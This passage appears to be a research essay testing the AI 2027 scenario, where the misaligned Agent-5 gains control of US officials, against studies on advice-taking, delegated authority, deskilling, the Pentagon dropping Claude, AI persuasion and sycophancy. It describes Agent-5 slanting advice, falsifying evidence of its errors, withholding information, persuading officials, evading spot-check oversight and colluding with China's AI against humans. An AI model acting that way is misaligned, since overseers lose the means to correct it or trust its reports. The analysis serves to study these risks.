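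These findings count against the idea that officials simply do whatever the best evidence supports. They are weaker grounds for doubting Agent-5's influence, because it can deal with many of the obstacles that usually stop good advice from becoming policy. A forecasting platform only gives a minister a probability, while Agent-5 can also tell her what to do, draft the order and find out which colleague is likely to object. By December 2027 every senior official has direct access to Agent-5, so its advice doesn't have to pass through a rival office to reach the person who decides.

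### Doctors and lawmakers with language models

Most of these experiments used simple statistical models or a single line of text from an unnamed "algorithm". Language models can explain their advice and answer follow-up questions, which might make professionals more willing to follow it.

Much like the national security professionals, doctors in an early trial gained little from an AI adviser. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave difficult cases to 50 doctors and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

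A year later, a trial in Pakistan showed the opposite danger. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the rest. They didn't have to look at the recommendations, and their training had covered how to check AI's answers.

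The older pattern holds only in part. Doctors can fail to use good advice from a language model, but they can also follow bad advice when it looks like the good advice around it. The second result is closer to the scenario, where Agent-5 mixes a little slanted advice with a lot of excellent advice. Both trials were small and used models that are now far behind the best.

Lawmakers may find it even harder to notice a language model's mistakes. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked them to write the official justification for each. An AI judge scored how close their versions were to the real documents, and the best three models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. The models did well on routine proposals, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but invented plausible-sounding,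 baseless reasons for politically unusual ones.

This experiment didn't test whether lawmakers would follow the models' advice, but it shows why they might react differently from the people who played admissions officers in the business school's experiment. Those participants learned the right answer after every prediction, so they saw the model's errors. A lawmaker who reads a fluent memo may never learn that its justification was made up.

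### What would bring sceptical officials round

None of these experiments found professionals accepting nearly everything a machine recommended. For the weight given to advice to rise from 0.3 or less to the near-total acceptance in the scenario's 2028, the adviser or the situation has to differ from those in the experiments, and they differ in several ways.

The most important difference is probably Agent-5's accuracy. The models in the 2015 experiments were at best about twice as accurate as the participants, and Dietvorst and colleagues left open what would happen if a machine were many times better. Agent-5 is many times better, and it also controls much of the evidence about its own mistakes, so officials would rarely see the kind of error that makes people stop relying on a machine.

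Agent-5 also loses almost nothing by letting officials make small changes to its plans. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. In 2028 humans still approve the high-level decisions. A general who moves a factory to another state, or cuts a programme's budget by 5%, may feel that the plan is his own.

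In the standard experiment, people write down their own estimate before they hear any advice, which gives them something to defend and to average with the advice. Busy officials often first learn of a problem from a memo that already contains a recommendation, before they have made an estimate of their own. The weights on advice measured in these experiments may therefore understate how far officials would follow an adviser that writes the first draft.

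Most of an official's decisions are also yes-or-no choices, so she can be quite sceptical of advice and still approve almost everything. Suppose she gives a programme a 40% chance of working and needs at least 50% to approve it. Agent-5 tells her the chance is 90%. If she gives its estimate a weight of only 0.3, her own estimate rises to 55% and she approves. With the same weight and the same advice, she would approve any programme she had initially given at least a 33% chance.

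She also hears from Agent-5 every day. If each new argument moved her 30% of the remaining distance toward Agent-5's view, five arguments would move her 83% of the way. A careful official would move less if the arguments repeated each other, but she would find it hard to tell whether five arguments from the same adviser are independent.

An adviser without charm could still be very accurate, hide its mistakes, write the first draft and accept small changes. The experiments therefore support the view that ordinary reliance could give Agent-5 most of its control over officials, but they don't show that this could happen as fast as AI 2027 describes. In the scenario, most officials trust Agent-5 within a few months of the first ones getting access in December 2027. The professionals in the experiments were stubborn, and real governments have ignored better forecasts for years.

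Some officials would probably resist longer, especially those who know a lot about AI or have lived through a scandal like the Dutch one. But Agent-5 doesn't need to win over all of them. In October 2027, four of the ten members of the Oversight Committee vote to stop using Agent-4, but OpenBrain keeps using it.

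## How useful advice becomes advice that officials cannot do without

Using Agent-5 is voluntary in *AI 2027*, and in December 2027 some people refuse. Others call them luddites if they object on principle and dinosaurs if their reasons are more mundane, though Agent-5 is always gracious. The people who refuse then lose out to rivals who use it.

Officials who use Agent-5, often for hours a day, soon feel that losing it would be as disabling as working without a laptop. Usefulness alone can make a tool indispensable, even if it has no charm. But people can depend on a laptop without obeying it, so dependence explains only part of Agent-5's hold over officials by mid-2028.

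### Why wary officials would use Agent-5 anyway

Suppose the secretaries of state and defence compete for the President's support, and each can use Agent-5 or refuse. If only one uses it, that official argues better and gains 3 points of influence, while the other loses 3. If both use it, their advantages cancel out. In either case, an official who uses Agent-5 also loses 1 point for the risk of depending on an adviser that may have goals of its own.

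| | Defence refuses | Defence uses Agent-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **State refuses** | State 0, Defence 0 | State −3, Defence 2 |
| **State uses Agent-5** | State 2, Defence −3 | State −1, Defence −1 |

If Defence refuses, State does better by using Agent-5 (2 instead of 0). If Defence uses it, State still does better by using it (−1 instead of −3). Defence reasons the same way, so both use it and end up with −1, although both would get 0 if neither used it. In this prisoner's dilemma, each official uses Agent-5 whenever the advantage over a rival outweighs the risk, so mild distrust isn't enough to stop them.

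Most officials in the scenario don't face this dilemma, because they think Agent-5 is loyal and see little risk in using it. The game shows why wary officials would probably use it too.

Rivals can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to hold back, especially if they will deal with each other for years and can see who cheats. But officials who agreed not to use Agent-5 would find cheating hard to detect, since an official could consult it in private and credit her staff with the result. The President could forbid everyone to use it, but he would risk falling behind China.

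How quickly officials lose out by refusing Agent-5's advice depends on their job. Voters can't replace a member of Congress before November 2028, when Agent-5's robot factories are already running, but a president can start ignoring a slow Cabinet member the same day. Competition would therefore probably push officials to rely on Agent-5 sooner in the administration than in Congress.

Bosses can also require staff to use AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an American official who won't meet with staff about a piece of work until they have run it through AI at least once. The official admits that AI is "not perfect" but wants to force the team to learn how to use it.

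### Why overloaded officials approve what they haven't checked

People who use an adviser are still free to disagree with it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a boss who has the right to overrule a subordinate often approves whatever the subordinate proposes.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The possible projects look identical at first, and at least one would be very bad for the boss. The boss and the subordinate can each investigate. The boss has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*.

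If the boss is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite. On average it is worth *αB* to her, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. She approves it, because it is worth something to her and choosing blindly could end in disaster. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before the cost of investigating, the boss can therefore expect

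*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

The second half of the formula covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. In those cases, the boss approves his proposal because that is her best option given what she knows, not out of laziness or blind trust.

The formula also shows how much she gains by informing herself, which is (1 − *αe*) × *B*. Suppose a human adviser finds an answer 60% of the time and the match between his interests and hers is 0.8. Being informed is worth 52% of *B* to her. If Agent-5 always finds an answer and she believes the match is 0.95, being informed seems to be worth only 5% of *B*, so she has about a tenth as much reason to investigate. If the true match is 0.2, being informed is actually worth 80% of *B*. Aghion and Tirole's boss knows how well her subordinate's interests match her own, but the officials don't, because Agent-5 has falsified the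 evidence.

Overload makes this worse. If an official can check 10 recommendations a week and her staff send her 20, she can check half. If Agent-5 lets her office deal with 200, she can check only 5%.

If she checks a random 5% of recommendations and always recognises slanted advice when she checks it, an adviser that slanted one recommendation every week would have only about a 7% chance of going undetected for a year. If she recognised slanted advice only one time in ten, that chance would be 77%. She could also concentrate on the most important recommendations, but she would probably choose them from summaries that Agent-5 had written.

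Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and several hold in the race ending. One is urgency, which leaves the boss little time to investigate. OpenBrain's decisions are urgent because it believes China is only months behind. A subordinate is also harder to overrule when it has several bosses who must agree first, as the members of the Oversight Committee must.

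In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his boss's also gains by keeping her badly informed, so he withholds information that would make it easier for her to investigate. Agent-4 does this in *AI 2027* when humans ask about its research. It pretends that all of it is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations.

An uninformed boss still has some power because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, she can sometimes refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that his project isn't harmful. This only works if she can tell a real proof from a fake one.

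Officials may also have good reasons to tolerate overload. Human subordinates show more initiative when they expect their boss to approve their ideas, and Aghion and Tirole argue that in a sense the best organisations are always overloaded. That reason is weaker with Agent-5, which would presumably work just as hard if officials overruled it more often. But any official who slowed down to check its recommendations would still fall behind rivals who approved all 200, so the pressure to use Agent-5 also pushes officials to trust it.

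### Whether people lose skills when AI helps them

Officials could still escape Agent-5's control if they could go back to working without it. There is little evidence on whether policymakers lose skills by using AI, but researchers have studied the question in doctors who perform colonoscopies.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way.

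Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Fortune (2025). But the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

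A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
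|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After they stopped using the AI, six of the 13 doctors did worse than before they started, five did better and two did about the same.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured how well they did without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies.

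The officials in the scenario are more like the Polish doctors, since they never stop using Agent-5. The Polish decline appeared within three months, which is fast enough for AI 2027's timeline. But the decline was about a fifth, far from helplessness, and the Norwegian results suggest that officials might recover if they lost access to Agent-5.

An official's judgement may be harder to recover than an endoscopist's skill at finding polyps. Endoscopists practise constantly, and their hospitals can measure how often they find polyps. A minister may negotiate only two treaties in her career and never learn whether she could have got better terms, so she might not notice that her judgement had declined.

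Institutions can also lose skills when the people who have them leave and their replacements never learn them. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns that policymakers who rely on AI for analysis and drafting may lose those abilities, both individually and as institutions. If a ministry stops hiring junior analysts because Agent-5 does their work, it won't have any senior analysts ten years later. This is a serious danger for real governments, but it happens too slowly to explain how Agent-5 gains control of officials in a year.

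### What happened when the Pentagon gave up Claude

Some political leaders already ask AI for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. The same year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Both men depended on chatbots far less than the scenario's officials depend on Agent-5.

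The American military came closer to depending on AI. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude was the first approved for classified military networks. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), AI tools became essential for work such as targeting weapons, planning operations and analysing information.

The Pentagon then insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude.

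Replacing Claude at the Pentagon looked difficult. "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Military Times found that some staff were delaying the change and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute with Anthropic ended. Some were searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

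The move went faster than that. By 10 September, about six months after the order, Michael told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. He also said that users of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. He had an obvious interest in making the switch look successful, but even a slower one would show that a large organisation can replace an AI system it relies on. Croxton (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, that the company had failed to overturn the designation.

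Some organisations had prepared for this. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin told KIOS that it expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake.

The military's use of AI was also still limited in September. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build AI agents or connect AI to an inbox. If this official's experience was typical, the Pentagon gave up Claude before its staff depended on AI for most of their work.

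### When dependence turns into obedience

The Pentagon depended on Claude but didn't obey Anthropic. Its dependence even seems to have made it less willing to accept the company's conditions. In a March statement, the Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting how the military could use an important capability.

Agent-5 can serve its own goals through its recommendations, so it never gives the officials an ultimatum. A few people in AI 2027 notice that it seems to downplay arguments for actions against its interests, but they can't prove it. An official deciding whether to replace Agent-5 would probably ask it for advice.

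An order to stop using Agent-5 would also affect the people giving it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told other people to stop using Claude, and one official told Military Times that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". In the race ending, Cabinet members and military leaders are among Agent-5's heaviest users, so they would have to give up their own best adviser, with no equally good one to switch to. Even if they could replace Agent-5 as quickly as the Pentagon replaced Claude, a phase-out that began in December 2027 would last until mid-2028, which would probably be too late.

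Officials don't have to give up Agent-5 to disobey it. They could keep it and reject some of its recommendations, as people do with human advisers. But rejecting one sensibly takes work, and the cost of that work rises as officials come to depend on Agent-5. Let *p* be the official's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is bad, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of an independent review. If a review would reliably expose bad advice, she should order one when

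*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the official at first thinks each recommendation has a 10% chance of being bad, and a review costs $5 million. She will order a review whenever more than $50 million is at stake. A year later, she has lowered her estimate to 2% because of Agent-5's record. Her analysts have moved to other work, so a review now costs $20 million. She approves recommendations without a review when less than $1 billion is at stake.

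Each of the official's decisions is reasonable given what she believes, and Agent-5 hasn't threatened or charmed her. It has become a better adviser than anyone else she could ask, and she has given up the means to find out when it is wrong. Depending on a tool becomes obeying it when the tool also chooses what to do and the user is no longer in a position to question its choices.

Governments could slow this down by keeping *c* low. Fourie and colleagues advise policymakers to remain able to do their work without AI, which in practice would mean employing some analysts who don't use it. Those analysts would be slower and usually less accurate than Agent-5, so they would look more like a waste of money with each year that passed without a scandal.

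## How strongly AI persuades people in measured conversations

In *AI 2027*, some people suspect Agent-5 despite its good record, and many of them become less suspicious only after long conversations with it. How believable this is depends on how much a conversation with an AI system can change the mind of someone who disagrees. Researchers have measured this in well over 100,000 conversations.

### AI against debating champions

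*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison with skilled humans. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. For example, if similar people ended at 50 on average in the control group and at 63 after talking to a persuader, the persuader's effect would be 13 points.

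The AI persuaders were six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The human persuaders included random members of the public, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Every group except the members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000.

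| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead, three studies pooled | AI's lead within the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | – |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | – |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | – | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | – |

The pooled column compares each group with AI's average over all three studies, about 13 points. The last column compares debaters only with the AI they competed against at the time. AI did better in the first study than on average, so its lead over the debaters is 6.0 points in the last column and 4.6 in the pooled column. The effect of coaching has to be measured within the last column, where AI's lead shrinks from 6.0 points to 4.1.

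The coaching took two four-hour sessions, in which debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect grew by only about one point, which may have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as AI's average of 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9.

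AI may already have achieved superpersuasion in text chats, although nobody in these experiments was an experienced negotiator, salesperson or politician. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. AI is still far from being able to convince anyone of anything, since about half of these opponents didn't support the policy even after talking to it.

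### Where the advantage came from

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then held some of the AI persuaders to human length and speed, with replies of about 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.6.

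Participants' ratings suggest that the slower AI's arguments had suffered more than its charm. They rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it about 12 points lower, but how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation only 6 or 7 points lower. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening also did no better than those who relied on facts.

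Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in effect between human and AI persuaders. This is good evidence that how much a persuader says matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. The restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims of the AI's messages together, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways.

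Even if the claims are what persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims. Like the smooth answers Goldman discusses, a long list is only a weak sign of expertise.

Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). False claims were also about as closely associated with changes of opinion as true ones.

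A minister could do better by asking her staff to check what she has heard. But if an aide needed ten minutes for each claim, checking all 37 claims from a 15-minute conversation would take more than six hours.

### What makes a model persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, examined why some models persuade better than others. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models on 707 political issues. Conversations moved people 41–52% further than a 200-word message by the same model.

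Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that sound more cunning, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its training did. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5. They also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. When the second model chose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, a small model that could run on a laptop improved from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

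Agent-5 would have much better material for this kind of training. It talks to the same officials every day and can see what they do next, so it could learn which arguments work on each of them. This might not help much, because adapting arguments to the individual never added more than one point in the 2025 experiments. But the models in those experiments knew only a person's initial opinion, her reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as her age and party. Agent-5 knows everything important that happens in the government, and nobody has tested personalisation with anything like that much information.

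Greater persuasiveness usually came with more inaccurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

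The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Agent-5 might avoid making false claims, since a superintelligence should easily find 37 true ones that favour its side. The minister's aide could then check every claim and find no errors, but still not learn what Agent-5 had left out.

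### Experiments in which AI had no advantage

Some research has found AI no more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These studies mostly tested old models. Nine of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 also compared single written messages instead of conversations. Someone writing one message in advance has time to fill it with facts, so AI's speed would give it little advantage. That fits the result with the slowed-down AI, although Hölbling and colleagues had too few studies to show that the type of model or conversation affected the results.

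A more recent null result is more relevant to Agent-5. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans hold three-minute conversations about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with models that leaned left or right on the issue. Some models were told to argue for one side, while others were told only to stay on topic and behave normally.

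The models that argued for a side moved people toward it by about 10 percentage points more than the same models behaving normally. In three minutes of normal conversation, a model's political leaning had no detectable effect on people's views, and the experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful.

Agent-5 does try to persuade officials, but it rarely argues openly for its own interests. It slants otherwise excellent advice, which falls somewhere between the two conditions in this experiment. If subtly slanted advice persuades more like normal conversation than like advocacy, the large effects in the other experiments overstate what Agent-5 could achieve without being noticed. Three minutes is also very short, and nobody has measured the effect of an adviser slanting its answers slightly for months.

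### Getting people to act

Agent-5 needs officials to sign things, and changing their opinions doesn't guarantee that they will. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or had a conversation about something else.

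Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but even the top of that range is well below Claude's 21.3 pence.

AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with AI about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

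Conversations full of facts about the issue changed opinions most, but they were the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, such as helping people plan when to act and asking for small commitments first, raised it by 23.7 points. Comparing combinations of models and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no relation between how far a combination moved opinions and how many signatures it won. They had only 15 combinations to compare in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relation.

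Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. This suggests that Agent-5 has an easier job than converting its opponents, since many of the officials already want to beat China and it may only have to get them to act on that by signing a particular order. However, signing a petition takes a minute and has no consequences for the signer. No experiment has tested whether AI can talk someone into a decision that could end their career.

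### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments rated the policies again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the conversations about Save the Children no longer had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

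More of the effect remains when less time has passed since the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on people's moral judgements lasted at least two weeks.

If Agent-5 persuaded a senator in a single conversation in December 2027, she would probably have returned most of the way to her original view by the following autumn. That might not matter if she had already voted for something hard to reverse, such as building the robot factories. But Agent-5 needs officials to keep complying for about a year, so one conversation wouldn't be enough.

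Agent-5 can bring up the same issue repeatedly, though. Suppose each conversation moves the senator by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later. If they talked about the issue once a month and the effects simply added up, she would be 14 points from her original view after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third, and would level off at just under 17.

With daily conversations and the same rate of forgetting, this calculation gives about 330 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The effect of each new conversation must therefore shrink at some point, perhaps because the senator has heard all the arguments. Agent-5 could change the senator's views much more if this happens after 50 conversations rather than three, but nobody has measured when it happens.

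### What changes when the listener is an official

Researchers have begun to study repeated contact with AI, though mostly outside politics. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI system for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How competent and useful people found the system, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated contact than on whether it knew anything about them.

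*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,400 Americans either had no conversations with AI or discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. If an official came to find her own staff tiresome in the same way, Agent-5's task would be easier. *Talk2AI* (2026) is closer to the scenario because it records persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults over four rounds, though four rounds are very few compared with months of daily use.

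Familiarity should also help Agent-5. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers with no track record, whereas officials have watched Agent-5 succeed for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the recipient already knows. But officials also know their human friends and long-serving aides, so AI may not have the same advantage over them as it had over strangers.

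Agent-5 also gets attention much more easily than a real campaign does, since officials choose to spend hours a day with it. Researchers paid their participants to sit through a political discussion and doubt that many people would do so voluntarily. For real campaigns, getting people to listen may be a bigger obstacle than persuading them once they do.

Video could work against Agent-5, even though AI 2027 treats its charismatic appearance as an advantage. In text, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at their pace, about 34 words a minute. People can speak at around 150 words a minute, and Agent-5 couldn't speak much faster and still be understood, so a human expert in the same meeting could present almost as many facts. Agent-5's face and voice might make up for the lost speed advantage, but none of these experiments tested AI persuasion by video. Agent-5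 could also send the official a long memo after the call.

Officials usually know more about policy than survey participants do, and knowledge seems to protect people slightly against persuasion by AI. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. Officials' loyalties probably protect them more. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when the AI argued against their own party, even though they risked nothing by changing their answer. A senator who changes her position may lose donors, allies and her seat. The published research is little help in estimating how much harder these risks would make her to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most of it concerns ordinary people's views on public policy in Britain and the United States.

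The biggest difficulty for Agent-5 may be that officials hear from other people. In the experiments, each participant talked to one persuader and then answered immediately, with nobody else there to argue back. A Cabinet member who has just heard Agent-5's case for a new weapons programme may next meet a budget director who wants the money for something else. The director may only have to name one cost that Agent-5 left out, rather than rebut every point.

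None of these experiments had an AI system and a human expert argue opposing sides to the same person, so they can't show how much of a 13-point effect would remain after a good reply. If the budget director replied a few days later, some of the effect would have faded. But the official could talk to Agent-5 again that evening, while the director might not get another meeting for a week.

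## Serving leaders' wishes and deceiving them as two ways to gain control

In November 2027, the Oversight Committee already wants to beat China and sell profitable products, and Agent-5 shows its members vivid prototypes of how they could do both. Agent-5 mostly doesn't have to change their opinions, which is the effect most persuasion experiments measure. Agent-5 also controls what the members learn about its safety.

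A lobbyist who drafts a senator's bill is serving her by giving her what she already wants. If he hides a report that his client's factory poisons a river, he is deceiving her by leading her to believe something false.

A review by the economist Emir Kamenica (2019) lists three broad ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives through payments or threats, making something easier for them to do, and giving them information. Agent-5 rarely uses blackmail, which is a kind of threat, and it has good reason not to use it more. An official who gives in to blackmail learns that his adviser is working against him. If Agent-5 serves his wishes or deceives him instead, he still thinks it is on his side.

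Better lie detection might help leaders keep control if Agent-5 would otherwise take it by lying to them, but even a perfect lie detector wouldn't help if they lose control because Agent-5 gives them what they ask for.

### Decisions that leaders already wanted to make

Some of the worst decisions in *AI 2027* don't depend on any lie from Agent-5. The Committee knew about the warning signs from Agent-4 when it voted to keep using the model, and OpenBrain's human leaders talked the President out of a pause with China.

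China's leaders make a similar mistake in the slowdown ending, the more hopeful branch. They suspect that their own AI is misaligned, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to know how to make AI safe without losing much speed. The leaders choose a method that seems right to everyone in the room, and *AI 2027* attributes this to wishful thinking.

Agent-5 can also serve American leaders honestly for a long time, because it wants many of the same things they do. Both want factories, robots and computing power, though Agent-5 wants to gather power for Agent-4 and the officials want to beat China. An official who checked its plans for a robot factory might find that they were the best available.

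Even the warning about Chinese weapons that Agent-5 gives the generals in 2028 may be largely true, since both countries have many new weapons by 2029. But China's AI systems urged China's leaders to build the Chinese weapons, and the generals don't know that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have agreed to support each other against humans.

### Whether flattery changes what people choose

The crudest way to serve a leader is to tell him he is right. AI systems tell users what they want to hear often enough that researchers have a name for it, sycophancy. If sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, an adviser could make a hesitant majority determined just by agreeing with it.

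Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on about 1,500 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to invest some money for a year, or how much tax someone owed. Each participant faced ten of these and first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided straight away, while others first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. In half the chats, the researchers had told the chatbot to boost people's confidence in their leanings.

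Even without that instruction, the chatbot took people's side. It also agreed with participants and flattered them in all 30 kinds of decision.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the person's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| How much likelier it was to mention an argument that supported the leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
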